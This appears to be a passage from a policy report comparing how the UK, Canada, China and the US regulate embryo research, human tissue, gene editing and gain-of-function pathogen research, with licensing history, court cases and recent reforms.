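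The HFEA also wants to decide for itself when to inspect clinics. Its inspectors found 131 breaches of the rules in 2024/25, six of them critical, but more than a third of the treatment and storage clinics they visited had none. The law requires them to visit good clinics as often as bad ones. The HFEA would like to visit the good ones less often and issue open-ended licences instead of ones that need renewing. This would save money, but the regulator would depend more on the data that clinics supply about themselves.

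Some fertility businesses are outside the HFEA's reach. Apricity, an online company that arranged IVF and sent patients to licensed clinics for the laboratory work, needed no licence because it never handled an egg or an embryo. When it closed suddenly at the end of 2024, the HFEA had no power to help its patients. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, described in Hansard (2026) a couple waiting for an embryo transfer who learned of the closure by mass email days before Christmas.

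### Embryo models and the definition of an embryo

Scientists can now use human stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These stem cell-based embryo models might help researchers explain miscarriage or identify medicines that are dangerous in pregnancy. Researchers can make them in large numbers without fertilising an egg. The models do not require an HFEA licence, and the 14-day limit does not apply to them.

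A new technique has cast doubt on the Act's definition of an embryo before. The 1990 definition referred to an embryo "where fertilisation is complete". After Dolly the sheep was cloned, scientists expected to be able to make a human embryo without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, argued in the High Court that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and won in November 2001. Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along.

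In 2008, Parliament rewrote the Act's definition of an embryo to include an egg undergoing any process that could produce one. But the Act still defines an embryo, in essence, as "a live human embryo", and does not specify how closely an embryo model must resemble an embryo to count as one. Thompson calls the definition vague and arguably inadequate.

Regulators and scientists currently treat embryo models as something other than embryos. A court might disagree, in which case scientists who had worked on the models without a licence would have committed a crime. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine, warned in June 2026 that legal action could in effect halt the research. In Australia, the research has already in effect been halted because the authorities treat some models as embryos.

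Since 2024 British researchers have had a voluntary code of practice, written by the Cambridge Reproduction research network and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the 1980s campaign. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts that it will be enough. If scientists made a model that could feel pain, for example, the public might demand sudden and severe restrictions. It proposes three changes to the Act:

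- The law would state that embryo models and embryos are separate things for the purposes of regulation.
- Nobody could place a model in the womb of a woman or an animal for reproduction.
- The regulator could test lighter forms of oversight in a "sandbox", a supervised trial with its own rules.

The HFEA also thinks Parliament may need to regulate embryo models, but without copying all the rules for embryos. That seems sensible while the models are crude, but it will become harder to defend as they improve. A model that could develop as far as an embryo would have the same potential to become a person, which was the reason for giving embryos special status.

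### From 14 days to 28

For its first 25 years the 14-day limit did not restrict research, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos growing for up to 13 days, then stopped because of the limit. In November 2024 the HFEA's board recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Scientists know little about development between the second and fourth weeks, when some pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin. Under the HFEA's plan, researchers would have to justify keeping embryos past 14 days for each project, and would stop as soon as they had their answer.

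Opponents of all embryo research, including the Catholic Church, believe that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation. They object even to the original limit because it lets researchers destroy embryos for other people's benefit, and they hold that careful regulation does not make this right. Supporters reply that an embryo a few days old cannot feel or want anything, that a large share of embryos die naturally, and that many of those used in research would otherwise be discarded. Opponents can answer each point, for example by arguing that natural deaths do not justify deliberate ones. The two sides disagree about whether potential alone gives an embryo a right to life, and no regulator's procedure can resolve that.

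Others accept the present law but oppose an extension. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had IVF treatment herself, told the Lords in June 2026 that individuation and identity matter to moral status, so research should not go past 14 days. Her objection is harder for the HFEA to answer because it relies on the same biology that the Warnock Committee used: after 14 days an embryo can no longer become twins, and it begins to form a body. The HFEA's board argued that extending the limit was consistent with special status, since scientists should learn as much as possible from every embryo they use. That is a reason to use donated embryos efficiently, but it would support research at 40 days as well as at 28, so the new limit needs its own justification.

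Critics in the 1980s also predicted that scientists would want to move any limit once it became inconvenient. Parliament has not changed the Act's limit in 36 years, which counts in the Act's favour. But the limit has restricted research only since about 2016, so its long survival is weak evidence of how well it would withstand pressure from scientists.

The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the limit, with a citizens' summit of more than 100 people broadly representative of the population. It said in June that it would publish its findings in autumn 2026. It aims to set out options for the government rather than argue for one.

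### Does the Act slow research?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the HFEA comes from people who support embryo research. Robert Winston, the fertility doctor who led the Hammersmith team, told the Lords in the same debate that the HFEA had been important in its time but was "no longer fit for purpose". He recalled that inspectors praised his laboratory one year as the best they had visited, and that different examiners condemned it the next year although nothing had changed. He blamed jealousy among examiners who were in private practice. His colleague Kate Hardy, who co-wrote the 1990 paper on embryo testing, was so upset that she gave up embryo research for good.

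This is Winston's account alone, and the HFEA did not have a chance to answer it in the debate. He gave no date, and today's inspectors do not decide on licences. But his story points to a harm that counts of refusals would miss, when scientists give up or never apply.

Other complaints are easier to check, and the HFEA itself makes several of them. Donors must consent to a named project, so patients whose clinic has no link with a suitable one may be unable to donate spare embryos for research. The HFEA proposes an embryo bank that would let patients give general consent and supply embryos to licensed projects. The bishop accepted that some donors would be content with this but wanted others to keep the right to choose a project, which the HFEA's proposal allows.

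Delays also occur in embryo testing for inherited disease, where the HFEA must approve each new condition. Applications rose from 45 to 84 in 2025–26, and the HFEA met its target of 60 working days for only 34% of them. These delays affect patients rather than research, but they show how a small regulator that must decide every case individually can fall behind when demand suddenly grows.

Baroness Deech, who used to chair the HFEA, said that other countries admired and copied the British model, and contrasted it with the United States, which does not license fertility clinics nationally. Winston claimed that foreign specialists laugh at the British system. Both spoke from personal experience. Baroness Nargund, a fertility doctor who sits on the HFEA's board, offered firmer evidence that regulation has helped patients. The rate of multiple births, the greatest health risk of IVF, fell from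 30% in the 1990s to 3%. The HFEA achieved this largely by working with doctors and patients' groups, since it has no direct power over a clinic whose rate stays high.

The Act's record on research is mixed. Britain approved genome editing in embryos within months and was the first country to legalise mitochondrial donation, so the Act has not prevented ambitious work. But only 19 establishments held research licences in 2024/25. Funding, the supply of embryos and the appeal of other fields may explain that as well as regulation does. Winston wants IVF to be an ordinary part of medicine, without a special regulator, and ministers have more than once proposed merging or abolishing the HFEA.

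### Where reform stands

Parliament has substantially rewritten the Act only once, in 2008. The HFEA's briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), concentrated on three aims from the 15 proposals of 2023, namely a legal duty to protect patients, authority over online services, and more proportionate sanctions. The HFEA would also like Parliament to be able to change research rules such as the 14-day limit by regulations, as it did for mitochondrial donation. MPs and peers would still have to vote, but they would not have to reopen the whole Act.

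Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, introduced a narrower bill in the 2024–26 session of Parliament to bring online providers under the HFEA, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Regulation) Bill* page. It did not become law. On 4 June 2026 Baroness Blake, speaking for the government, told the Lords that the Act needed updating but that there was no time in the current session. A month later, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*, ministers were still considering reforms, including powers over the unproven extra treatments that clinics sell to patients.

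Deech asked the government to appoint a select committee and publish a draft bill, as it had before the last revision. Blake promised only to consider the request. Deech replied that the work might take some years, and that ministers would never do it if they did not start now.

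## Human tissue in Britain, assisted reproduction in Canada and gene editing in China, 1999 to the present

Britain has a second licensing body for human biological material, the Human Tissue Authority (HTA). Ministers planned first to merge it with the HFEA and later to abolish both, but both survived. Canada set up an agency much like the HFEA, but the country's Supreme Court struck down the licensing powers before the agency had used them. China had no such regulator in 2018, when a scientist announced that he had altered the genes of two babies. It now divides the power to approve such work among hospitals, expert panels and a national ministry.

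### The children's organs

In 1999 a public inquiry was examining deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. According to Patient Safety Learning's *The Royal Liverpool Children's Inquiry Report*, a witness described the benefits of keeping hearts for study and teaching, and said Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool had the largest collection. Parents in both cities learned that hospitals had kept their children's organs after post-mortem examinations, often without telling them.

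The government appointed an inquiry into Alder Hey that December. Its report, published in January 2001, placed most of the blame on Dick van Velzen, a pathologist at the hospital from 1988 to 1995, who had ordered staff to keep every organ from every child he examined. *Report on organ retention condemns doctors, management, and coroner* (Hunter, 2001) lists the main findings as deception and malpractice by van Velzen, severe management failings, and an evasive, paternalistic attitude towards the parents. Some families held more than one funeral because the hospital kept finding further remains.

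The Human Tissue Act 1961 had made this easy. Whoever lawfully possessed a body, usually the hospital, could let staff keep parts of it for research or teaching if reasonable enquiries gave no reason to think that relatives objected. The Anatomy Act of 1832 had worked in much the same way. A hospital could ask vague questions and treat a family's silence as permission, and the 1961 Act set no penalty for not asking. The General Medical Council struck van Velzen off the medical register in 2005, but English prosecutors brought no charges.

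### What the Human Tissue Authority licenses

The Human Tissue Act 2004 replaced this with two requirements. Anyone who stores or uses human tissue for research, teaching or display normally needs consent, and the place where the work happens normally needs a licence. Breaking either rule can bring up to three years in prison. The Human Tissue Authority opened in April 2005 and began licensing research and anatomy in 2006.

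Consent has to be a positive act, so silence no longer counts. Living donors decide for themselves. After a death, the person's own recorded wishes come first, then the decision of anyone the person nominated, then that of the closest relative. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* explains that donors can agree to a single project or give broad consent that covers studies not yet planned. Researchers won one large exception while the bill was before Parliament. Scientists may use tissue left over from a living patient's treatment without consent if they cannot identify the patient and a research ethics committee has approved the study.

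The HTA's licence covers premises and activities, whereas the HFEA licenses each embryo project separately. According to HTA's *How licensing works under the Human Tissue Act*, the licensed activities are:

- anatomical examination, which means dissection for teaching or study
- post-mortem examination
- removing tissue from a dead person
- storing bodies or tissue for research and certain other purposes
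- storing anatomical specimens
- displaying bodies or tissue in public

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, for example, has a licence that covers all the relevant research in its main building, and its scientists do not apply for their own (LSHTM's *Human tissue*). One named person, the "designated individual", supervises the work and is responsible for the suitability of staff and practices.

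The ethics committee is the main check on an ordinary study, and the HTA does not assess whether a particular study is worth doing. A laboratory that keeps samples only for one project approved by a recognised ethics committee does not need a licence to store them. The licence matters most for tissue banks, which hold thousands of samples for future research.

Even this fairly light system drew complaints. The Act applies to almost any material that contains human cells, apart from eggs, sperm and embryos outside the body. A scientist who studies gut bacteria in stool samples therefore comes under a law that Parliament passed because hospitals had kept dead children's organs. Scotland's separate law covers only tissue from the dead.

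Licence holders told Justin McCracken, who reviewed both authorities for the government, that they cared more about the indirect cost of compliance than about the regulators' budgets. His *Review of the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority* (2013) recommended moving the law closer to Scotland's by excluding saliva, urine, faeces, microscope slides and tissue blocks from the material it covers. He also wanted to end the need for a licence to remove tissue from dead donors for approved research. His case was strong because stool samples pose little of the danger that led to the Act, and ethics committees already review the studies that use them. The government promised to review the legislation, but Parliament has not narrowed the definition of the material covered.

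The licensing rules concentrated on consent and the handling of tissue, and did little to establish who was entering mortuaries at night. Between 2005 and 2020 David Fuller, a hospital electrician in Kent, sexually abused the bodies of about 100 women and girls in mortuaries that the HTA licensed. An inquiry into the case made recommendations for every place that looks after the dead. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), the HTA updated its guidance in December 2025 to ensure that anatomy schools record adverse incidents.

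### British regulators that closed, and two that nearly did

In 1989 newspapers reported that Turkish men had sold their kidneys to private patients in London. Parliament banned the trade within months and set up the Unrelated Live Transplant Regulatory Authority. Transplants from living donors who were not close blood relatives of the recipient, including spouses, needed the authority's approval, which it gave only after checking that nobody had paid or pressured the donor. The HTA took over this work in 2006 and now approves all organ donations by living people.

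Britain set up the United Kingdom Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority in 1997, when companies were breeding pigs whose organs might suit human patients and scientists feared that pig viruses would infect the patients and spread. The authority examined proposals for animal-to-human transplants but had no statutory powers, and no British surgeon transplanted a whole pig organ while it existed. The government closed it in 2006 and left any future trials to the drug regulator and ethics committees.

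Ministers also planned to replace the HFEA and the HTA with a single Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos. A parliamentary committee strongly criticised the plan. Shirley Harrison was already chairing both bodies when the government dropped it in 2007, according to Clinica's *UK search for HFEA (Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority) chairperson*.

The coalition government formed in 2010, which had promised to cut the number of public bodies in health, went further and proposed to abolish both authorities by 2015. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, would take over most of their work, and a new Health Research Authority would oversee embryo research.

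In a 2012 consultation, 75% of the 109 responses opposed the transfer and 8% supported it, according to the Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013). More than half of respondents mentioned the authorities' specialist expertise. Almost half thought the Care Quality Commission was not ready for the work and would neglect it in favour of its other duties. The British Fertility Society, whose members work in fertility clinics, was the main dissenter. It argued that IVF had become ordinary medicine and no longer needed a special regulator.

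Only 11 of the responses came from individuals, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. Many came from hospitals, universities and professional bodies that dealt with the regulators. The licence holders among them probably preferred a regulator they knew to a larger one that would have to learn the subject.

The government dropped the planned transfer in January 2013 and asked McCracken to consider a merger. He found little overlap between the two bodies and thought a full merger would risk losing expertise and public confidence for a modest saving. He recommended combining only their finance and support services, which he expected to save £2.8 million over ten years. In July ministers agreed to keep both authorities.

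The next threat may come from a wider reorganisation. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, the body that runs the health service, and merge it into the health department. The HTA's *Strategic Change* (2025) warned board members to expect notable changes in the department that oversees the HTA. The HFEA was still holding regular meetings in May 2026.

### Canada's agency without licences

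Canada's government appointed a Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies in 1989, and the commission reported in 1993. It recommended that Parliament ban some practices and that a national agency license the rest. In 1995 ministers asked clinics to observe a voluntary moratorium on several practices. They introduced a bill the following year, but it lapsed when an election was called. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004, eleven years after the report.

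The Act closely followed the commission's recommendations. It banned human cloning, animal-human chimeras and payment for surrogacy, and provided for licensing clinics and embryo research, according to TheCourt.ca, a law blog. It also created Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, an agency that opened in 2006.

Quebec had already challenged the Act. Canada's constitution gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law, while the provinces control hospitals and most private and professional dealings. Parliament had no general power to regulate medicine, so it wrote the licensing scheme as criminal law. Treating patients or experimenting on embryos would be a crime unless the clinic or scientist held a licence.

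To count as criminal law in Canada, a statute needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal purpose, such as protecting the public from a danger or a moral wrong. Nobody doubted that the Act had a prohibition and a penalty, but Quebec argued that the licensing sections had no criminal purpose, because fertility treatment was a medical service that the state wanted patients to have. The Quebec Court of Appeal agreed in 2008.

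The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) split four to four, with one judge in between. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and three others would have upheld the whole Act. They thought Parliament had set out to suppress harmful uses of reproductive technology and needed detailed rules to separate them from acceptable ones. Justices Louis LeBel and Marie Deschamps, joined by two others, thought the Act combined bans that suppressed wrongs with licensing sections meant to make a beneficial practice safe, and that regulating the beneficial practice was the provinces' job. They pointed out that the royal commission had separated the practices it condemned from those it wanted to see done well.

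Justice Thomas Cromwell decided the case. He agreed that most of the disputed sections regulated medical practice and research, and struck them down. He upheld the rules on donors' consent, the minimum age of donors and the repayment of surrogates' expenses, because these rules were close to ordinary criminal prohibitions. The outright bans remained in force because Quebec had not challenged them. One of them makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to alter an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants could inherit.

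A licensing scheme can still be valid criminal law after the ruling. In 2000 the same court had upheld a federal scheme for licensing gun owners because guns are dangerous and the scheme protected public safety. Mitchell, in *Not a General Regulatory Power*, takes the 2010 decision as a sign that a majority of the judges had grown uneasy about Parliament using criminal law to regulate ever more activities. Four of the nine judges would have upheld the assisted reproduction scheme, so the decision gives lower courts uncertain guidance.

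The agency never issued a licence. The licensing sections could not take effect until the government had written regulations, and the government said it was waiting for the court to rule (BioNews' *Canadian court hands fertility regulation to provinces*). For four years the agency had a board, staff and a budget but could not issue licences. After the ruling, the 2012 federal budget abolished the agency, and the health department took over its remaining duties. Quebec had meanwhile passed its own law requiring fertility centres to hold a licence, but most other provinces left regulation of the clinics to the medical profession.

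### China after He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment as reckless and unnecessary, because safer ways of preventing infection already existed.

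A 2003 Chinese guideline already forbade implanting edited embryos, but *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2022) describes its sanctions as mild and its enforcement as lax. According to The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, He Jiankui's experiment involved at least two hospitals, and he got past four institutions. Official investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval.

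In December 2019 a court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine without a qualification, and sentenced He to three years in prison. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* points out that his other offences, including the use of an unproven technique on embryos, broke only administrative rules and ethical norms. A qualified doctor who did the same might have avoided prison.

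Legislators closed that gap in December 2020. Since March 2021 it has been a crime for anyone, including a qualified doctor, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The usual maximum sentence is three years in prison, but especially serious cases carry three to seven years. Judges decide what counts as serious. The crime covers only implantation, so editing an embryo in a dish remains legal.

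The Biosecurity Law, also passed in 2020, requires official approval for high- or medium-risk biotechnology work. Two sets of rules issued in 2023 strengthened ethics review. The first requires hospitals, universities and research institutes to have committees of at least seven members to review research on people.

The other set, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), adds a second review for seven listed fields, including basic research that alters the DNA of human eggs, sperm or early embryos. After the institution's own committee has approved a project, a government department convenes at least five outside experts, and two-thirds of them must agree before the project can go ahead. The department normally answers within 30 days. Because the scientist must wait for approval that may be refused, this comes close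 to a licence, though a temporary panel makes the decision and the penalties depend on other laws.

Two of the seven fields involve software. One is the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, and the other is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. The definitions depend on what a system can do and do not mention compute, so a developer may have to judge before training whether a model will have the listed abilities.

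The newest layer is a regulation on new biomedical technologies, known as Order 818, which China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 May 2026. It applies to medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules and are not yet in clinical use in China. With the earlier rules, it produces this division of responsibility:

| Activity | Who must approve it | What the national authorities do |
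|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos in the laboratory | The institution's ethics committee, then an expert panel | Keep a register of approved projects |
| Implanting an edited embryo | Nobody can | Prosecute |
| Testing a new cell or gene technique on patients | The hospital's academic and ethics committees | Receive a filing, evaluate it, and suspend or stop the study if necessary |
| Using the technique in ordinary care | The National Health Commission, the health ministry | Decide after technical and ethical evaluation |
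| Testing a drug or medical device | Bodies named in separate drug and device laws | Regulate it as a drug or device |

China's final rules for tests on patients are looser than its first draft. Three months after He's announcement, the government published draft rules that would have required national approval for clinical research on gene editing and other high-risk techniques (Normile, 2019, *China tightens its regulation of some human gene editing, labeling it 'high-risk'*). Some researchers worried that this would burden uncontroversial work. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that Order 818 replaced the proposed approval with a filing. A top-grade hospital's own committees review the study, and the hospital then notifies the ministry within five working days.

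Officials describe China's system as "broad entry, strict exit", according to Cisema's *China Issues Landmark Regulation on Biomedical New Technologies*. The ministry's experts may not evaluate a new cell technique until after the hospital has treated its first patient, whereas the American drug rules described earlier let the regulator object before the first volunteer takes a drug. Under principles issued in April 2026, the ministry will consider a technique for ordinary care only if it is highly personalised or treats a rare disease, and only if no comparable drug is on sale or in late trials.

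This arrangement is suited to preventing the commercial abuse that worried the ministry, since some institutions had been profiting from experimental treatments (Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026)). Hospitals may not charge patients during the research stage and can charge for the treatment only after national approval.

Under Order 818, a hospital that runs a study its committees have not approved now faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or five to ten times its gains if those reach 1 million yuan. For a forbidden experiment the maximum doubles, and the people responsible can be banned from clinical research for life. The order's filing system is less suited to a case like He's, because he concealed his experiment and forged his paperwork, and regulators can learn from filings only what hospitals submit. The order therefore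 also lets inspectors enter clinics, copy records and seal rooms, and it promises rewards to informants whose reports turn out to be true.

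## Dangerous pathogens in the United States, 1995 to the present

American laboratories need official approval to possess certain dangerous germs, but no comparable law covers experiments that might make a germ more dangerous. Since 2012 the federal government has controlled those experiments mainly by deciding which ones to fund, much as the NIH controlled recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

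### Plague by post and the select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Owning them broke no law, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting why he wanted them, and won a conviction. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023), laboratories that exchanged human pathogens at the time did not have to register or report the transfers to the federal government.

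In 1996 Congress ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health, known as select agents, and to regulate their transfer. A laboratory had to register before it sent or received a select agent, but one that already had plague bacteria and never shipped any could keep them without registering.

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax, which made 22 people ill and killed five, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. A 2002 law extended the controls to possession and use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program together. CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program* explains that Congress wanted a regulator with authority over who could hold the agents, and how and where they could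 do so.

Suppose Marlow, the invented laboratory introduced earlier, wants to study plague. Its application to register lists the germs, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against a list of disqualifications, such as serious criminal convictions. Inspectors examine the building and return periodically. Officials can refuse the application, so this "registration" is a licence. Anyone who knowingly holds a listed germ without it can go to prison for up to five years.

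The rules apply whoever pays for the work. The 244 organisations registered in 2020 included companies (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022), and the total had fallen to 230 by 2024. The regulations also require advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug when the germ is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. These provisions are the closest the United States comes to licensing dangerous experiments on germs.

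The programme is better at stopping an outsider like Harris than an insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with anthrax, had sent the 2001 letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case.

The list also causes problems when a new disease appears. HHS kept the virus that causes COVID-19 off it because hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to meet the programme's reporting and inspection rules, officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law lets HHS waive those rules in an emergency for no more than 60 days, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). In 2021 HHS listed only certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus, made by adding genes that help the 2003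 SARS virus cause disease.

### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam added three mutations to the virus, then infected a series of ferrets, each with samples from the one before, until the virus began to spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put an altered H5N1 surface protein on a human flu virus.

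Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government's biosecurity advisers first asked journals to leave out the details of the ferret experiments, then in March 2012 supported publication of revised papers. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year, resuming in January 2013.

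Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the experiments, arguing that nature was more likely than a laboratory to start a pandemic and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this research, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. His doubts about the benefits have some support. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the work had taught scientists how germs infect people, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

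In March 2012 the federal government told agencies to search their funded projects for "dual use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could misuse. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Rules issued in 2013 required a departmental review before the Department of Health and Human Services funded certain work on H5N1 bird flu.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

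Accidents at government laboratories added to the pressure. In June 2014 CDC staff sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing it was dead, and in July FDA researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

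HHS replaced the pause with a permanent review process in December 2017. If Marlow had asked the NIH to pay for its bird flu experiment, the proposal would have gone through four steps:

1. Scientists judged its merit, as they would for any grant.
2. NIH staff decided whether they could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a germ likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people, which someone had made more transmissible or more harmful. If the staff thought not, HHS never saw the proposal.
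3. A panel of HHS officials asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work as well, and whether Marlow could do the work safely.
4. The panel advised the NIH to fund the project, to fund it with changes, or to refuse. The NIH made the final decision.

The panel's questions resemble those that British inspectors ask about animal experiments, but it had few projects to review. Mary Denigan-Macauley of GAO said that the NIH had forwarded only three in five years, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. The public learned from a magazine report in 2019 that the panel had approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier. According to Reason (2025), the panel allowed almost everything it reviewed.

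Three projects are too few to tell whether the panel was lenient, since it may have seen only well-prepared proposals. The earlier decision about which projects to refer mattered more. GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could reach different conclusions about the same proposal. Nobody outside the NIH routinely checked the projects its staff decided not to refer. The NIH was also the main funder of this research, which put it in a position like the Atomic Energy Commission's. GAO treats separation from the organisations being overseen as a condition of effective oversight.

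GAO also found that little was known about who sat on the panel, so outsiders could not tell whether its members had the right expertise, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

### From the 2024 policy to a ban on funding

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have combined the dual-use and pandemic rules and sent more studies to special review. It was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, gave it an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

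On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days and a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In June the NIH told grant holders to review their own projects. The agency said it would end funding for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for it elsewhere.

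The replacement took more than a year. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct germ. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

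Under the 2017 framework, officials could decide that an experiment like Marlow's was worth the danger. The 2026 policy makes that much harder, because the experiment is meant to help bird flu spread among mammals, which is one of the forbidden outcomes. A reviewer may still weigh its possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm.

It remains unclear whether the ban covers research that might unintentionally produce such an outcome. The scientist must declare the possibility in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution then helps assess the risks and plan changes to the experiment to prevent the outcome. One national review body advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible, on whether the work falls outside the ban. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no such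 concern. This improves on 2017, when the referral decision had no regular check.

Scientists disagree about the policy's likely effects. The American Society for Microbiology said that the definitions were broad enough to impede the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch told *Science* that the possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case reviews because no list could anticipate everything that biologists might do.

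The policy required agencies to set up the review body by 18 October and publish guidance for institutions by 17 November, but they appear to have announced neither by early December. This matters to researchers because projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Work that the government does not fund

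All these rules are conditions on federal money. A university that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, but these penalties don't affect a company that takes no grants. If Marlow were privately funded, it would still need select agent registration, because H5N1 is a select agent. Officials would check its security and containment, but no rule would require them to ask whether the experiment was worth the risk.

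The same gap can exist at universities with federal grants. In 2022 Boston University scientists put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, which were engineered to be vulnerable to the virus. Officials at Fauci's institute, which funded some of the laboratory's other work, said they learned of the experiment from the press. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell them. The city's health commission had approved the experiment under local rules, as happens in nearby Cambridge.

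The 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must now screen all their biological research and report privately funded gain-of-function work each year. The policy only encourages others to do the same, and it acknowledges that stopping all American organisations would take a statute. The NIH's draft replacement for its recombinant DNA guidelines would cover all laboratory work with biohazards at institutions it funds, but it would also remain a condition of funding (NIH, 2026).

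Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, have proposed the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board in the executive branch, outside the funding agencies. No agency could fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. Its decisions would be binding, according to LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), unlike those of the 2017 and 2026 review bodies, which only advise.

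Paul presents the bill as a response to oversight failures that the COVID-19 pandemic revealed. Other supporters focus on conflicts of interest. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) want independent experts to make the final decision instead of the NIH. Robert Redfield directed the CDC during the first year of the pandemic.

Much of the scientific criticism of the 2026 policy would also apply to the board. If "high-risk" is vague, a board with binding powers could delay useful work for months. Its members would also have to come from a small field in which many experts know or compete with the applicants. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that infectious disease specialists have asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose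 its members. Reviewers under the 2017 framework depended on the NIH for referrals and saw three projects in five years. A board that did not depend on those referrals would see more, which is a fairly good answer to the first question.

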